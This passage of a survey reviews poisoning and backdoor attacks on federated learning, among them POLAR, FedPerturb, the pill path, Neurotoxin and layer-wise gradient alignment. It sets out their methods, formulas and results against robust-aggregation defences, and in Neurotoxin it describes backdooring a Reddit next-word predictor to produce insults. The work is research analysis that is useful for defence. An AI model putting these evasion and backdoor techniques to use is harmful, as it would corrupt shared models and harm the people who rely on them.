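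The low BSR of an empty set discourages POLAR from selecting no layers at all. Yu and colleagues credit the penalty with this, but its formula does the opposite, since $\log p_l$ keeps falling as $p_l$ approaches zero.

### Results by network and defence

The main experiments train ResNet18 and VGG19 on CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network (CNN) on Fashion-MNIST, all with non-IID data. The table gives the average BSR over the last ten rounds, in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs for layer substitution and POLAR. BadNets is an ordinary backdoor that poisons every layer. FLARE compares clients' models by their internal representations of a few sample inputs, and RLR reverses the server's step on parameters where too few clients agree on the direction of change.

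| Network | Defence | BadNets | Layer substitution | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | None (FedAvg) | 90.9 | 90.2 ± 0.8 | 90.7 ± 1.7 |
| ResNet18 | FLARE | 5.8 | 59.9 ± 0.3 | 73.6 ± 1.2 |
| ResNet18 | FLDetector | 7.4 | 97.0 ± 1.9 | 96.4 ± 1.4 |
| ResNet18 | FLTrust | 89.4 | 84.3 ± 29.2 | 88.2 ± 2.6 |
| ResNet18 | FLAME | 7.6 | 93.0 ± 0.1 | 92.7 ± 0.4 |
| ResNet18 | RLR | 59.8 | 80.6 ± 0.7 | 90.6 ± 0.3 |
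| ResNet18 | Multi-Krum | 3.6 | 87.9 ± 0.5 | 91.2 ± 1.0 |
| VGG19 | None (FedAvg) | 78.7 | 89.4 ± 2.0 | 91.4 ± 0.2 |
| VGG19 | FLARE | 45.8 | 65.0 ± 2.5 | 74.7 ± 1.5 |
| VGG19 | FLDetector | 16.9 | 85.1 ± 1.0 | 87.9 ± 1.0 |
| VGG19 | FLTrust | 6.3 | 62.1 ± 28.8 | 77.5 ± 2.0 |
| VGG19 | FLAME | 8.3 | 59.6 ± 11.6 | 75.8 ± 2.3 |
| VGG19 | RLR | 73.5 | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 89.2 ± 1.6 |
| VGG19 | Multi-Krum | 7.3 | 41.5 ± 4.2 | 83.4 ± 1.2 |
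| CNN | None (FedAvg) | 100 | 80.7 ± 0.8 | 94.8 ± 0.7 |
| CNN | FLARE | 2.6 | 76.3 ± 1.5 | 92.4 ± 0.1 |
| CNN | FLDetector | 67.2 | 96.0 ± 0.2 | 97.1 ± 0.7 |
| CNN | FLTrust | 69.1 | 77.7 ± 6.2 | 82.8 ± 0.6 |
| CNN | FLAME | 0.1 | 75.7 ± 0.6 | 78.6 ± 0.3 |
| CNN | RLR | 16.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 11.6 ± 7.4 |
| CNN | Multi-Krum | 0.1 | 77.9 ± 1.4 | 76.7 ± 0.6 |

POLAR has a higher BSR than layer substitution in 18 of the 21 comparisons, and its three losses are all by about a point or less. The median difference over all 21 is about 5 points in POLAR's favor. Against FLTrust, the two methods differ mainly in consistency. POLAR gave nearly the same result in every run, while layer substitution varied so much that the gap between their averages on ResNet18 is not meaningful. On VGG19 under FLAME, POLAR had a higher BSR but lower accuracy on ordinary inputs (52%, against 63% for layer substitution),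 which a server's operator might notice.

The paper's headline gain of "up to 40%" comes from VGG19 under Multi-Krum, and it depends heavily on the baseline. The gain shrinks from 42 points to about 7 when measured against the 76% that Zhuang and colleagues report for their own attack. Multi-Krum accepted 91% of malicious updates in their experiment but only 39% in Yu and colleagues' rerun, so the rerun may not have reproduced the steps that disguise the update. Even in the rerun, layer substitution could plant the backdoor, reaching 92% in its best round compared with 97% for POLAR, but it couldn't keep the backdoor in place.

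POLAR still comes out ahead when Zhuang and colleagues' published averages replace the reruns throughout. It leads in 20 cases and is level in one, with a median gain of 7.5 points and a maximum of 20. Comparisons between papers are rough, however. For BadNets on VGG19 under FLDetector, one paper reports 17% and the other 95%.

Choosing layers well doesn't help much against RLR on the small network, where POLAR does worse than BadNets. Zhuang and colleagues reached 66% there with a variant that reverses the signs of the changes in the critical layers, so that RLR's reversal restores them. The direction of the changes evidently mattered more than the choice of layers.

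### Computing cost and exhaustive search

With the default settings, POLAR tests 500 spliced models per round, whereas layer substitution needs at most 124 for ResNet18. The appendix gives two sets of running times. In the first, layer substitution takes 88 seconds and POLAR takes 127, which makes POLAR 44% slower. In the second, both times are exactly 200 seconds longer, with no explanation, which makes POLAR only 13% slower.

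An attacker can also shorten the search. Against RLR on ResNet18, five learning steps took 78 seconds and gave a BSR of 86%, while layer substitution took 88 seconds and gave 81%. Two steps gave only 66%, but more local training raised that to 89%.

Yu and colleagues compare POLAR with "enumeration", but to keep the search feasible they test only sets of two layers. ResNet18 has 1,891 such pairs. These are the average BSRs over three runs:

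| Defence and data | Layer substitution | POLAR | Search over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLR, IID | 65.5% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| RLR, non-IID | 80.6% | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| Multi-Krum, IID | 89.3% | 95.9% | 94.5% |
| Multi-Krum, non-IID | 87.9% | 91.2% | 87.3% |

The pair search took 789 seconds, about 2.4 times as long as POLAR's 327, and showed that two well-chosen layers perform about as well as POLAR's larger sets. This weakens the combinatorial argument, because an attacker on this network can find good sets without learning, by searching only a tiny fraction of the enormous number of possible sets. The search skips almost all of the $2^N$ sets, so it can't show that POLAR comes close to the best one.

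### Whether POLAR adapts to the server

POLAR's algorithm doesn't use real-time feedback from the server's aggregation, although Yu and colleagues say it does and their threat model lets the attacker observe that feedback. The reward compares two models that the client builds and tests locally, before the server receives anything. The pseudocode in the appendix confirms this, since the selection procedure's only inputs are the clean model, the poisoned model and a way to measure BSR. A target set that Multi-Krum would certainly reject therefore gets the same reward as an equally effective one that it would accept.

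The method accounts for detection only through the penalty, a crude substitute that treats all layers alike. ResNet18's tiny final weight matrix is penalized as much as one of its largest convolutional layers. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 20 increased the malicious acceptance rate (MAR) from 88% to 97%, but that test used RLR, which adjusts individual parameters instead of accepting or rejecting whole updates, so it is unclear what acceptance means there. BadNets also had a MAR of 97% under RLR on ResNet18 with IID data.

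The server can still influence POLAR indirectly, through the next global model. If the server accepts poisoned updates, the global model gradually acquires the backdoor. Each additional layer then adds less to the BSR, so the penalty shrinks the set. This could explain why POLAR selects fewer layers as training proceeds. If the server rejects the updates, the layers still add to the BSR and the reward doesn't favour a smaller set, although a smaller one might be accepted. POLAR's good results under several defences show that its choices often evade detection, but not that it changes them in response to the defence. It would be evidence of such a response if POLAR chose different layers under different defences from the same starting model, or changed its choice after the server switched defences.

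The rule-based attack responds more directly, because its client can simulate the server's check and drop layers until the update passes. Reinforcement learning can also take the server's response into account. *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) rewards an attack according to how the simulated global model performs after aggregation and any defence. The method tunes the poisoned training and the share of parameters to alter in each layer, and it reached a BSR of about 100% within 100 rounds under both Krum and the median. But the attacker must know which defence the server uses. The method trains in simulation because a live system offers too few chances to attack and too little feedback to learn from. POLAR avoids this difficulty only by leaving the server out of its reward.

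Another attack, 3DFed, does use live feedback. It checks whether the server accepted its backdoored models and adjusts later ones accordingly (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025, *MARS*). Zhuang and colleagues left this feedback step out of their experiments because it needs several malicious clients working together, and their set-up allowed only one per round.

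## Choosing single parameters or a narrow subnetwork

An attacker who poisons one of ResNet18's largest layers changes a fifth of the model. Some researchers have designed attacks that change far less, reasoning that a small fraction of the parameters is enough to poison the model and that changing the rest only makes an update easier to notice.

An attacker who changes fewer parameters can move each one further without making the update longer. Suppose a malicious client can add a change of total length $B$ before a defence rejects its update. If the client spreads the change evenly over $n$ parameters, each one moves by $B/\sqrt{n}$. If it uses only $m$ of them, each one moves by $B/\sqrt{m}$, which is $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as far. With 0.5% of the parameters, that is $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14 times as far.

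The arithmetic is the same for any 0.5% of the parameters, so the attacker still needs a rule for choosing them. In published attacks, the attacker chooses parameters for their influence on the output, for the strength of their connections, or because honest clients seldom change them.

### Weights before batch normalisation

Jin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *FedPerturb*, describe an untargeted attack that changes less than 0.5% of ResNet18. In each round the malicious clients first train honestly. They average their updates over the target parameters, reverse the sign of that average and multiply it by a factor $c$. The rest of each update stays honest. The factor is set so that the whole update grows to $S$ times its honest length:

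$$c = \sqrt{\frac{(SN)^2 - (N^2 - N_T^2)}{N_T^2}}$$

Here $N$ is the length of the client's honest update and $N_T$ is the length of the averaged update over the target parameters alone. Jin and colleagues use $S = 1.5$. If the target parameters account for a tiny part of the update, $c$ can be very large.

In ResNet18, the attacker targets convolutional filters that are followed by batch normalisation. Each round, the attacker picks one of the last four convolutional layers at random and selects the 2% of its filters with the largest norms. The attacker uses layers near the output because training passes corrections backwards from there, so a disturbance reaches more of the network.

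Batch normalisation lets this attack make a much larger change to its target, because clients send the change in the running statistics along with the change in the weights. Jin and colleagues report that a first-round ResNet18 update has a length of about 400 with the statistics and only about 20 without them. The following table shows the effect on the attack, assuming that the target's own update has a length of 1 (an invented figure) and the server takes a plain average of 50 equally weighted clients. The last two rows are measured in honest steps, so −4 means four times the honest change in the wrong direction.

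| | Statistics left out | Statistics sent |
|---|---|---|
| Length of honest update | 20 | 400 |
| Factor $c$ | 22 | 447 |
| Movement of target parameters, 10 malicious clients | −3.7 | −89 |
| Movement of target parameters, 1 malicious client | +0.5 | −8 |

A single malicious client outweighs the other 49 when clients send the statistics, but without them the target parameters still move in the honest direction.

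The advantage also grows from round to round. When a filter's weights become ten times larger, so do its outputs, and their variance becomes a hundred times larger. Clients then measure and send a much larger running variance, which increases the norm of their updates and allows a larger $c$ in the next round. In the ResNet18 experiment, the norm of the attacked weights rose from 8.4 to 160, a factor of 19, while the norm of the corresponding running variance rose from 34 to 3,389, a factor of 100.

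Enlarging a filter shouldn't ruin a network by itself, because batch normalisation divides the filter's output by the output's standard deviation. Jin and colleagues attribute the collapse to abnormally large parameters. Running statistics that lag behind the weights may also contribute. Jin and colleagues did not test a server that leaves the statistics out or limits them separately, but judging by the arithmetic, either step would probably remove most of the attacker's advantage.

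For networks without batch normalisation, the attack targets the biases of the final layer. There is one for each class, so a ten-class model has ten target parameters. Each bias adds directly to its class's score, so a large enough one makes the model predict that class for every input.

### FedPerturb's results

The main experiments use 50 clients, ten of them malicious, and IID data. The attacker doesn't know which defence the server uses. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, without and with the attack. Among the defences, SignGuard compares the shares of positive and negative values in each update, DnC looks for outliers in a random sample of the parameters, and centred clipping limits how far an update can lie from the previous round's result.

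| Defence | ResNet18, filters | VGG11 with batch normalisation, filters | VGG11 without it, ten biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 87.9 → 16.4 | 85.2 → 10.3 | 80.4 → 47.5 |
| Median | 87.4 → 87.7 | 84.5 → 84.7 | 78.5 → 78.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 87.3 → 32.0 | 84.9 → 84.4 | 78.7 → 79.6 |
| SignGuard | 86.8 → 10.0 | 84.5 → 16.3 | 80.5 → 70.4 |
| DnC | 88.0 → 10.1 | 85.0 → 19.9 | 77.7 → 9.3 |
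| Centred clipping | 88.1 → 10.0 | 85.2 → 10.0 | 80.0 → 14.0 |
| FLAME | 86.6 → 34.4 | 83.4 → 28.3 | 74.8 → 78.0 |
| FLTrust | 87.4 → 10.0 | 83.2 → 10.3 | 80.1 → 79.9 |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy, so in many of these cases the attack left the model no better than chance. Using the median stopped the attack every time. Ten clients out of 50 can't move any parameter's median far, however extreme their own values are, so concentrating the attack on a few parameters doesn't help.

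The two VGG11 columns suggest how much batch normalisation helps the attacker. FLAME and FLTrust worked on the version without it but failed completely on the version with it. The comparison isn't clean, because the attack targets filters in one network and biases in the other.

With one malicious client out of 50 (2%), ResNet18's accuracy fell to 13% under plain averaging, 20% under SignGuard, 38% under centred clipping and 60% under DnC. FLAME and FLTrust kept it above 86%. But VGG11 with batch normalisation lost no more than about half a percentage point with one malicious client, and a small Fashion-MNIST network was similarly unaffected. Jin and colleagues found a threshold in each network, below which the attack did little and above which training collapsed. They attributed ResNet18's low threshold to its larger number of batch normalisation layers.

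Their label for a collapsed model, "D", is less reliable than the accuracy figures. They assign it when the test loss exceeds 1,000 or becomes undefined, and one unattacked Fashion-MNIST model with 89.9% accuracy also has it.

The results are better evidence for attacking weights before batch normalisation than for selecting filters precisely. On ResNet18, Jin and colleagues varied the share of filters from 0.1% to 50% of the chosen layer and $S$ from 1.1 to 5. The attack failed only under FLAME when $S$ was 2.5 or more, and under SignGuard when the share and $S$ were both at their highest. An attacker who can use half of a layer's filters doesn't need a precise selection rule. They also report no comparison with randomly chosen filters or with filters in early layers.

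*Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2024) measures influence differently, using a pruning method to find the weights most sensitive to disturbance. Engineers use such methods to decide which weights a network can do without. The attack makes large changes to the sensitive weights and adds a slow-building change to evade defences that examine parameters individually. Accuracy fell by up to 55% with IID data, and some models diverged with non-IID data. Because the attack combines the two parts, these results can't be attributed to the sensitive weights alone.

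### A subnetwork at an arbitrary place

Parameters scattered through a network may not work together, but a narrow path from input to output can carry a signal by itself. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) showed that one such path is enough for a backdoor. The attack overwrote some of the stored weights of finished models on users' devices, outside federated learning.

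The attacker first trains a separate network, usually one channel wide, to output a value near 0 on ordinary images and a large value, such as 20, when the trigger appears. The attacker then picks a path of the same shape in the victim model, overwrites it with the trained network and sets the weights between the path and the rest of the model to zero. A weight of 1 connects the path's output to the score of the attacker's chosen class.

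The choice of path can be arbitrary, so the attacker needs to know the victim's architecture but none of its weights. In VGG-16 the path takes up less than 0.05% of the model. These are the median results on CIFAR-10 over ten separately trained models of each type:

| Network | Backdoor success rate | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100% | 0.2 points |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | 99.7% | 0.6 points |
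| ResNet-110 | 99.7% | 3.5 points |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.7% | 9.4 points |

The backdoor works wherever the attacker puts it, because the attacker supplies the whole mechanism and does not rely on the original weights. The location affects only how much ordinary accuracy the model loses. Qi and colleagues observed that a model's subnetworks contribute very unequally to its performance, and the loss was greatest in small or narrow networks, which have less spare capacity.

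An attacker in federated learning can't overwrite the global model directly, because the server averages the malicious update with others. Honest clients also keep training the weights in and around the subnetwork the attacker poisoned.

### Following the strongest connections

*Poisoning with A Pill* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to untargeted attacks on federated learning. The "pill" is a path that the attacker chooses by its weights and poisons gradually over many rounds. The path is one neuron or channel wide until the last two layers, where it has one neuron per class.

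The attacker starts from a random neuron in the first layer. In each later layer, the attacker adds up the weights from the neurons already chosen to each candidate and picks the candidate with the highest sum. In an invented example, the starting neuron connects to three neurons in the second layer with weights 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, so the attacker picks the second. If that neuron connects to four neurons in the third layer with weights 0.7, −1.2, 0.1 and 0.5, and the network has two classes, the attacker picks the two with the highest weights, the first and the fourth. Each of these then connects to one output.

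The rule is ambiguous, as the example shows. Guo and colleagues justify it by citing pruning research in which weights with large magnitudes matter most, but ranking by sums puts −1.2 last, even though it has the largest magnitude.

Because the search builds the path one layer at a time, it can also miss the strongest path overall. For example, it would take a connection of 0.9 over one of 0.8, even if the first leads to a neuron whose best onward connection is 0.1 and the second leads to one with an onward connection of 0.9. Guo and colleagues accept this limitation because a full search would be slow and a defender could repeat it to find the same path, whereas a random starting point is hard to guess.

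After finding a path, the malicious client trains a copy of the model for extra epochs, runs an existing attack on it, and keeps only the part of the result that lies on the path. It inserts this part into an estimate of an honest update and gradually drives the weights connecting the path to its surroundings towards zero. It then rescales the update to disguise it. The attacker can keep the same path throughout training or search again on one of several schedules.

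By the layer sizes in the paper, the path through the four-layer Fashion-MNIST network has 278 of about 140,000 weights, or 0.2%. In the AlexNet model for CIFAR-10, it has about 450 of 6 million, or less than 0.01%. The poison is confined to this path, but cutting the path off from the rest of the network changes many more weights. In the Fashion-MNIST network, about 15,200 weights connect the two under the rule as described, or another 11% of the model.

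### Error rates with and without the path

Guo and colleagues added their method to four untargeted attacks. Sign-flipping reverses and enlarges an update. The Trim attack is tailored to the trimmed mean and the Krum attack to Krum, while Min-Max pushes an update as far as a distance limit allows. The table shows error rates before and after adding the path, on Fashion-MNIST with IID data and ten malicious clients out of 50. Bulyan, one of the defences, selects updates as Krum does and then takes their trimmed mean.

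| Defence | No attack | Sign-flipping | Trim attack | Krum attack | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 0.109 | 0.943 → 0.667 | 0.243 → 0.618 | 0.116 → 0.735 | 0.183 → 0.702 |
| FLTrust | 0.107 | 0.114 → 0.115 | 0.109 → 0.576 | 0.109 → 0.155 | 0.110 → 0.303 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.105 | 0.108 → 0.764 | 0.139 → 0.638 | 0.189 → 0.715 | 0.431 → 0.668 |
| Bulyan | 0.105 | 0.126 → 0.379 | 0.146 → 0.284 | 0.201 → 0.422 | 0.330 → 0.327 |
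| Median | 0.123 | 0.136 → 0.523 | 0.174 → 0.453 | 0.172 → 0.578 | 0.183 → 0.514 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.106 | 0.116 → 0.314 | 0.179 → 0.219 | 0.137 → 0.310 | 0.218 → 0.314 |
| FLDetector | 0.115 | 0.118 → 0.646 | 0.116 → 0.115 | 0.786 → 0.637 | 0.825 → 0.778 |

The method works against Multi-Krum, where sign-flipping went from almost no effect to an error rate of 0.764. The median also defended poorly against it, although it stopped FedPerturb completely. This is probably because FedPerturb relies on extreme values, which the median ignores, while the pill attack stays closer to the range of honest clients' values and shifts the model steadily over many rounds.

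Confining sign-flipping to a small part of the model weakened it under plain averaging, where the error rate fell from 0.943 to 0.667. No defence was checking the updates, so confining the attack had no benefit. With only 10% of clients malicious, the error rate fell further, from 0.964 to 0.320.

The paper's table doesn't support its summary's claim that every enhanced attack except sign-flipping gets past all the defences, including FLTrust and FLDetector. Under FLDetector, the enhanced Trim attack left the error rate at 0.115, the same as with no attack, an exception noted in the paper's appendix. The Krum and Min-Max attacks already defeated FLDetector in their original form, and adding the path lowered the error rates they caused. Sign-flipping had little effect against FLTrust with or without the path.

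Guo and colleagues report that the path helped in 23 of 28 cases with IID data and the same number with non-IID data, but the non-IID count is 21 by their published error rates. Some gains are tiny, such as 0.001 for sign-flipping under FLTrust. The paper gives the best result for each case from six schedules for renewing the path, which favours the new method in close comparisons.

On CIFAR-10 the improvement was more consistent. By the published figures, the path raised the error rate in 69 of 72 cases, and under Multi-Krum the rate reached 0.88 to 0.92, about as bad as random guessing. However, the unattacked models already had error rates of 0.44 to 0.58. DnC resisted the attack best, with error rates of at most 0.58. On MNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten digits, the path sometimes weakened the attack. With IID data, for example, the error rate of Min-Max under Bulyan fell from 0.731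 to 0.273.

### Whether the strongest path matters

Guo and colleagues tested the search by comparing it with a reversed version that follows the least important connections. The original search produced a higher error rate in 41 of 56 cases (73%), which is reasonable evidence that more important connections are better targets for an untargeted attack.

But the weakest path also beat the original attacks in 41 of 56 cases, compared with 44 of 56 for the strongest path, by the figures above. So most of the benefit came from something the two versions share, such as the narrow shape, the isolation from the rest of the network, the extra training or the disguise.

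Much of the attack's effect comes from its disguise, which consists of two rescaling steps, one adjusting the angle and the other the distance. For the Trim attack under Multi-Krum, the error rate was 0.638 with both steps, 0.364 without the angle step and 0.122 without the distance step. Every version tested kept the narrow path. Applying the same disguise to an attack on the whole model would show how much the path contributes.

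### Parameters that honest clients seldom change

The attacks on influential parameters assume that the attacker keeps taking part. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens to a backdoor after the attacker leaves. Honest clients keep training the model, and they may erase part of the backdoor whenever they change a parameter it uses.

Neurotoxin therefore avoids the parameters that honest clients change most. The attacker uses the previous round's combined update to predict the next one, ranks the parameters by how much they changed, and excludes the top $k$ per cent. The attacker then trains on poisoned data but sets the gradient to zero for the excluded parameters.

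Excluding a few parameters can be enough because those few account for most of the change in honest clients' updates. Suppose five parameters changed by 9, 2, −1, 1 and 0.5 in the last round. The squared length of the update is 87.25, and the first parameter contributes 81 of it, so an attacker who excludes only that parameter avoids 93% of the squared length.

Zhang and colleagues measure a backdoor's *lifespan*, the number of rounds after the attack ends for which the backdoor still works on more than half of the test inputs. Their main experiment trains a next-word predictor on Reddit comments. In each of the 80 attacked rounds, one of the ten devices is malicious. The three sets of triggers are the openings of sentences about nationalities, skin colours and roads, and the backdoored model completes them with insults. The server clips the norm of every update.

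| Share of parameters excluded | Nationalities | Skin colours | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary backdoor) | 44 | 78 | 124 |
| 1% | 131 | 120 | 302 |
| 3% | 122 | 187 | 292 |
| 5% | 197 | 123 | 235 |
| 15% | 132 | 22 | 51 |
| 25% | 49 | 4 | 24 |
| 35% | 40 | 1 | 11 |
| 45% | 6 | 1 | 16 |

Excluding 1% to 5% of the parameters made the backdoor last longer than an ordinary one in every case, usually two or three times as long. Excluding 15% shortened its lifespan for two of the three trigger sets, and excluding 35% shortened it for all three. Zhang and colleagues explain that excluding too many parameters makes the backdoor too hard to learn.

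At its best settings, Neurotoxin's selection rule excludes only 1% to 5% of the parameters and leaves the rest available for poisoning, so the attack is not narrow. The table is also evidence against confining a backdoor to parameters that honest clients never update, at least in this network, because the backdoor needed some of the parameters they update more.

The gain was largest for backdoors that honest training erases quickly. The lifespan rose from 32 rounds to 122 when the trigger was a single common word, and from 78 to 123 when it was three words. Image models also benefited. On CIFAR-10, excluding 5% of the parameters raised the lifespan from 116 rounds to 405. It also cut the largest curvature of the backdoor's loss from 899 to 210, so small shifts in the parameters weaken the backdoor less.

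Backdoors in quiet parameters can be more sensitive to noise. When the server added a little random noise to every parameter, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell by about a quarter, from 17 rounds to 13, and Neurotoxin's fell by 41%, from 70 to 41. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary backdoor already has to survive disturbance from honest clients, so extra noise makes less difference to it. Even with the noise, Neurotoxin lasted about three times as long as the ordinary backdoor.

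### Importance against durability

When an attacker damages a parameter that strongly affects ordinary predictions, honest clients tend to make large corrections to it. Attacking such parameters therefore does damage quickly, but changes last longer in parameters that have little effect on ordinary predictions.

The two attacks conflict only partly, because they measure different things. The pill search uses the size of a weight, while Neurotoxin uses how much the weight changed in the last round. Late in training, when the model has settled, a large weight can barely change between rounds. An attacker could in principle look for weights that are both large and nearly unchanged, but neither paper measures how much the two groups overlap.

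The choice of parameters also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack aims to damage ordinary predictions, but such damage can expose a backdoor. *F3BA*, the backdoor attack in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023), therefore does the opposite of the pill search and selects the parameters least important to the normal task, usually about 1% of each layer. It then flips the signs of those weights where they disagree with the trigger, so that the network responds more strongly to it. For example, a negative weight on a bright trigger pixel lowers the neuron's output, and making that weight positive raises it.

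Guo and colleagues adapted Neurotoxin to untargeted attacks and compared it with the pill method, which gave a higher error rate in 24 of 28 cases. With IID data, excluding the parameters that honest clients change most, as Neurotoxin does, weakened the Trim attack under six of the seven aggregation rules and left it unchanged under the seventh, FLTrust. This is consistent with the idea that an untargeted attacker needs those same parameters. The results are weak evidence about Neurotoxin's original purpose, which is to make an attack's effects last, because the experiment measured damage only during the attack.

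Another of their experiments comes closer to testing durability. They reduced the malicious share of clients in steps from 20% to 5% during training. Sign-flipping with the pill under Multi-Krum then ended with an error rate of 0.216, compared with 0.764 when the share stayed at 20%. Honest clients may have repaired the early damage, as expected if the path runs through parameters that matter for their own training, or the smaller number of attackers may have done less damage. Removing the attackers and counting the rounds until the model recovered, as Zhang and colleagues did for backdoors, would separate the two explanations.

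## Changing every layer within limits instead of choosing

Choosing which layers to poison makes sense only if leaving the rest of the model unpoisoned helps the attacker. Honest clients change every layer in every round, so a change alone isn't suspicious. On a rival view, detection depends on how far each layer departs from normal. An attacker could then poison every layer, as long as none changes more than it would in an honest client's update.

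### Small shifts to every parameter

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) first made the case for changing every layer within limits. Its attack moves every parameter by a small multiple $z$ of that parameter's standard deviation across clients, whereas defences at the time assumed that an attacker had to change at least a few parameters by a lot. With 20% of clients malicious, the attack cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by 50%.

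Geometry helps explain why this works. Suppose that each of $d$ parameters varies independently between honest clients, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about $2d\sigma^2$. If a poisoned update lies $z\sigma$ from the mean in every parameter, its squared distance from an honest update is about $(1+z^2)d\sigma^2$. With $z = 0.5$ this is $1.25d\sigma^2$, so the poisoned update is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other, and Krum would tend to select it. Honest deviations also point in random directions and largely cancel in the average, whereas the attacker can push in the same direction every round. A later attack, PoisonedFL, is based on this consistency.

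The attacker has to know the mean and spread of honest updates. Baruch and colleagues estimate both from the malicious clients' own data, which requires several malicious clients and the same data distribution across all clients. The Min-Max attack in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) sets one limit on the distance of the whole update instead of one for each parameter. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report that their attacks reduced accuracy 1.5 to 60 times as much as earlier ones.

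*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested both attacks with 1,000 clients, of which the server picked 10% per round, and found very uneven results. On MNIST, neither attack pushed the error rate above 7% under any of 13 aggregation rules. On CIFAR-10, the 2019 attack pushed it to 83% under Multi-Krum and 74% under the median, but only to about 15% under FLAME and FLDetector. Min-Max pushed it to 90% under Multi-Krum but had almost no effect under the median. Zhao and colleagues blame the weak results on the low chance that the server picks a malicious client, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they used the same number of clients for both datasets.

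FedPerturb changes under 0.5% of ResNet18. In these CIFAR-10 tests, it had an error rate of 14% under Multi-Krum and 77% under FLAME, nearly the opposite of the 2019 attack's pattern.

Mouri and colleagues tested the older attacks with 20% of clients malicious. On MNIST, when the server used a defence, the 2019 attack lowered accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points and Min-Max lowered it by 4 to 35. On CIFAR-10, the 2019 attack lowered accuracy by 62 points under FLAME, the defence that stopped it in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The two set-ups differ in the network and the number of clients, among other things, so it's hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

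Mouri and colleagues' own attack, XFED, also shifts the whole update, and it caused a 68-point drop in that last case. An attacker who only wants to damage the model can evidently succeed with a single limit on the whole update. Planting a backdoor is harder because the update must still produce a specific behavior in the model after the attacker has shrunk it.

### A separate limit for each layer

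Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning via Adaptive Layer-wise Gradient Alignment*, keep the backdoor in every layer and limit each layer separately. The malicious client takes the previous global update, $r = w_t - w_{t-1}$, as its picture of normal behaviour. It trains on poisoned data, compares each layer $g_l$ of its own update with the same layer $r_l$ of the reference, and multiplies the layer by

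$$s_l = \min\left(1, \frac{\|r_l\|}{\|g_l\|}\right)$$

If a layer has moved further than it did in the last global update, the client scales the layer's change down to the length of that earlier change. It leaves the other layers as they are. The client does this after every pass through its data, so later training can partly make up for what the scaling removed.

Each layer has its own limit because poisoning lengthens the updates to some layers more than others. Yang and colleagues measured updates to VGG19 and found that the ratio of malicious to honest length varied from layer to layer. In the following invented example, only the third layer's update is too long.

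| Layer | Last global update | Poisoned update | After one limit for the whole model | After a limit for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Third | 4 | 14 | 4.9 | 4 |
| Fourth | 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Whole update | 5 | 14.3 | 5 | 5 |

Both methods shorten the whole update to a length of 5. The single limit shrinks three layers whose length was already normal to about a third of that length, and it still leaves the third layer too long.

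### What the method assumes about consecutive rounds

The last global update is a useful reference only if most of the clients behind it were honest and honest clients will send similar updates in the current round. The first condition usually holds when attackers are a small minority, while the second depends on how steadily training proceeds. Mouri and colleagues also estimate normal behaviour from past global models, but they expect the distance between successive models to match the distance between honest clients only after enough rounds. They use the median over all past rounds because early rounds and successful attacks can be unusual, whereas Yang and colleagues use only the latest round.

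Even in steady training, the reference is shorter than a typical honest update, because clients' individual deviations partly cancel in the average. Suppose ten honest updates share a component of length 3, and each also has an independent deviation of length 4 at right angles to it. Each update has length 5, but their average has a length of only about 3.3. The limit is therefore stricter than it has to be, particularly with non-IID data. This makes the poisoned update harder to detect by its length, but also weaker.

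The client also needs two consecutive global models. A phone that takes part once in ten rounds wouldn't normally have both, unless the server sends every model to every client or another malicious client passes on the earlier one.

### Comparison with layer substitution

Yang and colleagues used almost the same set-up as Zhuang and colleagues, with exactly one malicious client among the ten in each round. Training lasted 300 rounds on non-IID data. Malicious clients trained for six local epochs per round and honest ones for two. The experiments used both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Because CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, an attack on it counts as failed only if its backdoor success rate (BSR) is below 1%.

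The table gives the average BSR (in per cent) over the last ten rounds, first for layer substitution and then for layer-wise limits. Multi-Metrics is a defence that combines three distance measures.

| Defence | VGG19, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 / 96.2 | 95.1 / 97.2 | 61.9 / 96.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 76.4 / 96.0 | 92.4 / 97.0 | 89.2 / 94.4 |
| FLTrust | 96.6 / 96.7 | 95.5 / 91.9 | 87.5 / 98.5 |
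| FLAME | 78.9 / 97.5 | 89.7 / 97.5 | 72.9 / 99.9 |
| Multi-Metrics | 84.6 / 94.6 | 93.1 / 97.5 | 83.5 / 97.1 |
| DnC | 93.6 / 96.9 | 94.5 / 97.3 | 63.4 / 98.1 |
| RLR | 91.6 / 97.4 | 89.4 / 98.0 | 83.8 / 100.0 |
| FLARE | 94.1 / 97.3 | 93.6 / 96.3 | 80.7 / 98.2 |

Layer-wise limits gave a higher BSR in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was ResNet18 under FLTrust on CIFAR-10, where the new attack's results varied a lot between runs. The median gain was about 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on CIFAR-100. The ranking was the same against an eighth defence, DeepSight, and layer substitution failed completely against it on CIFAR-100.

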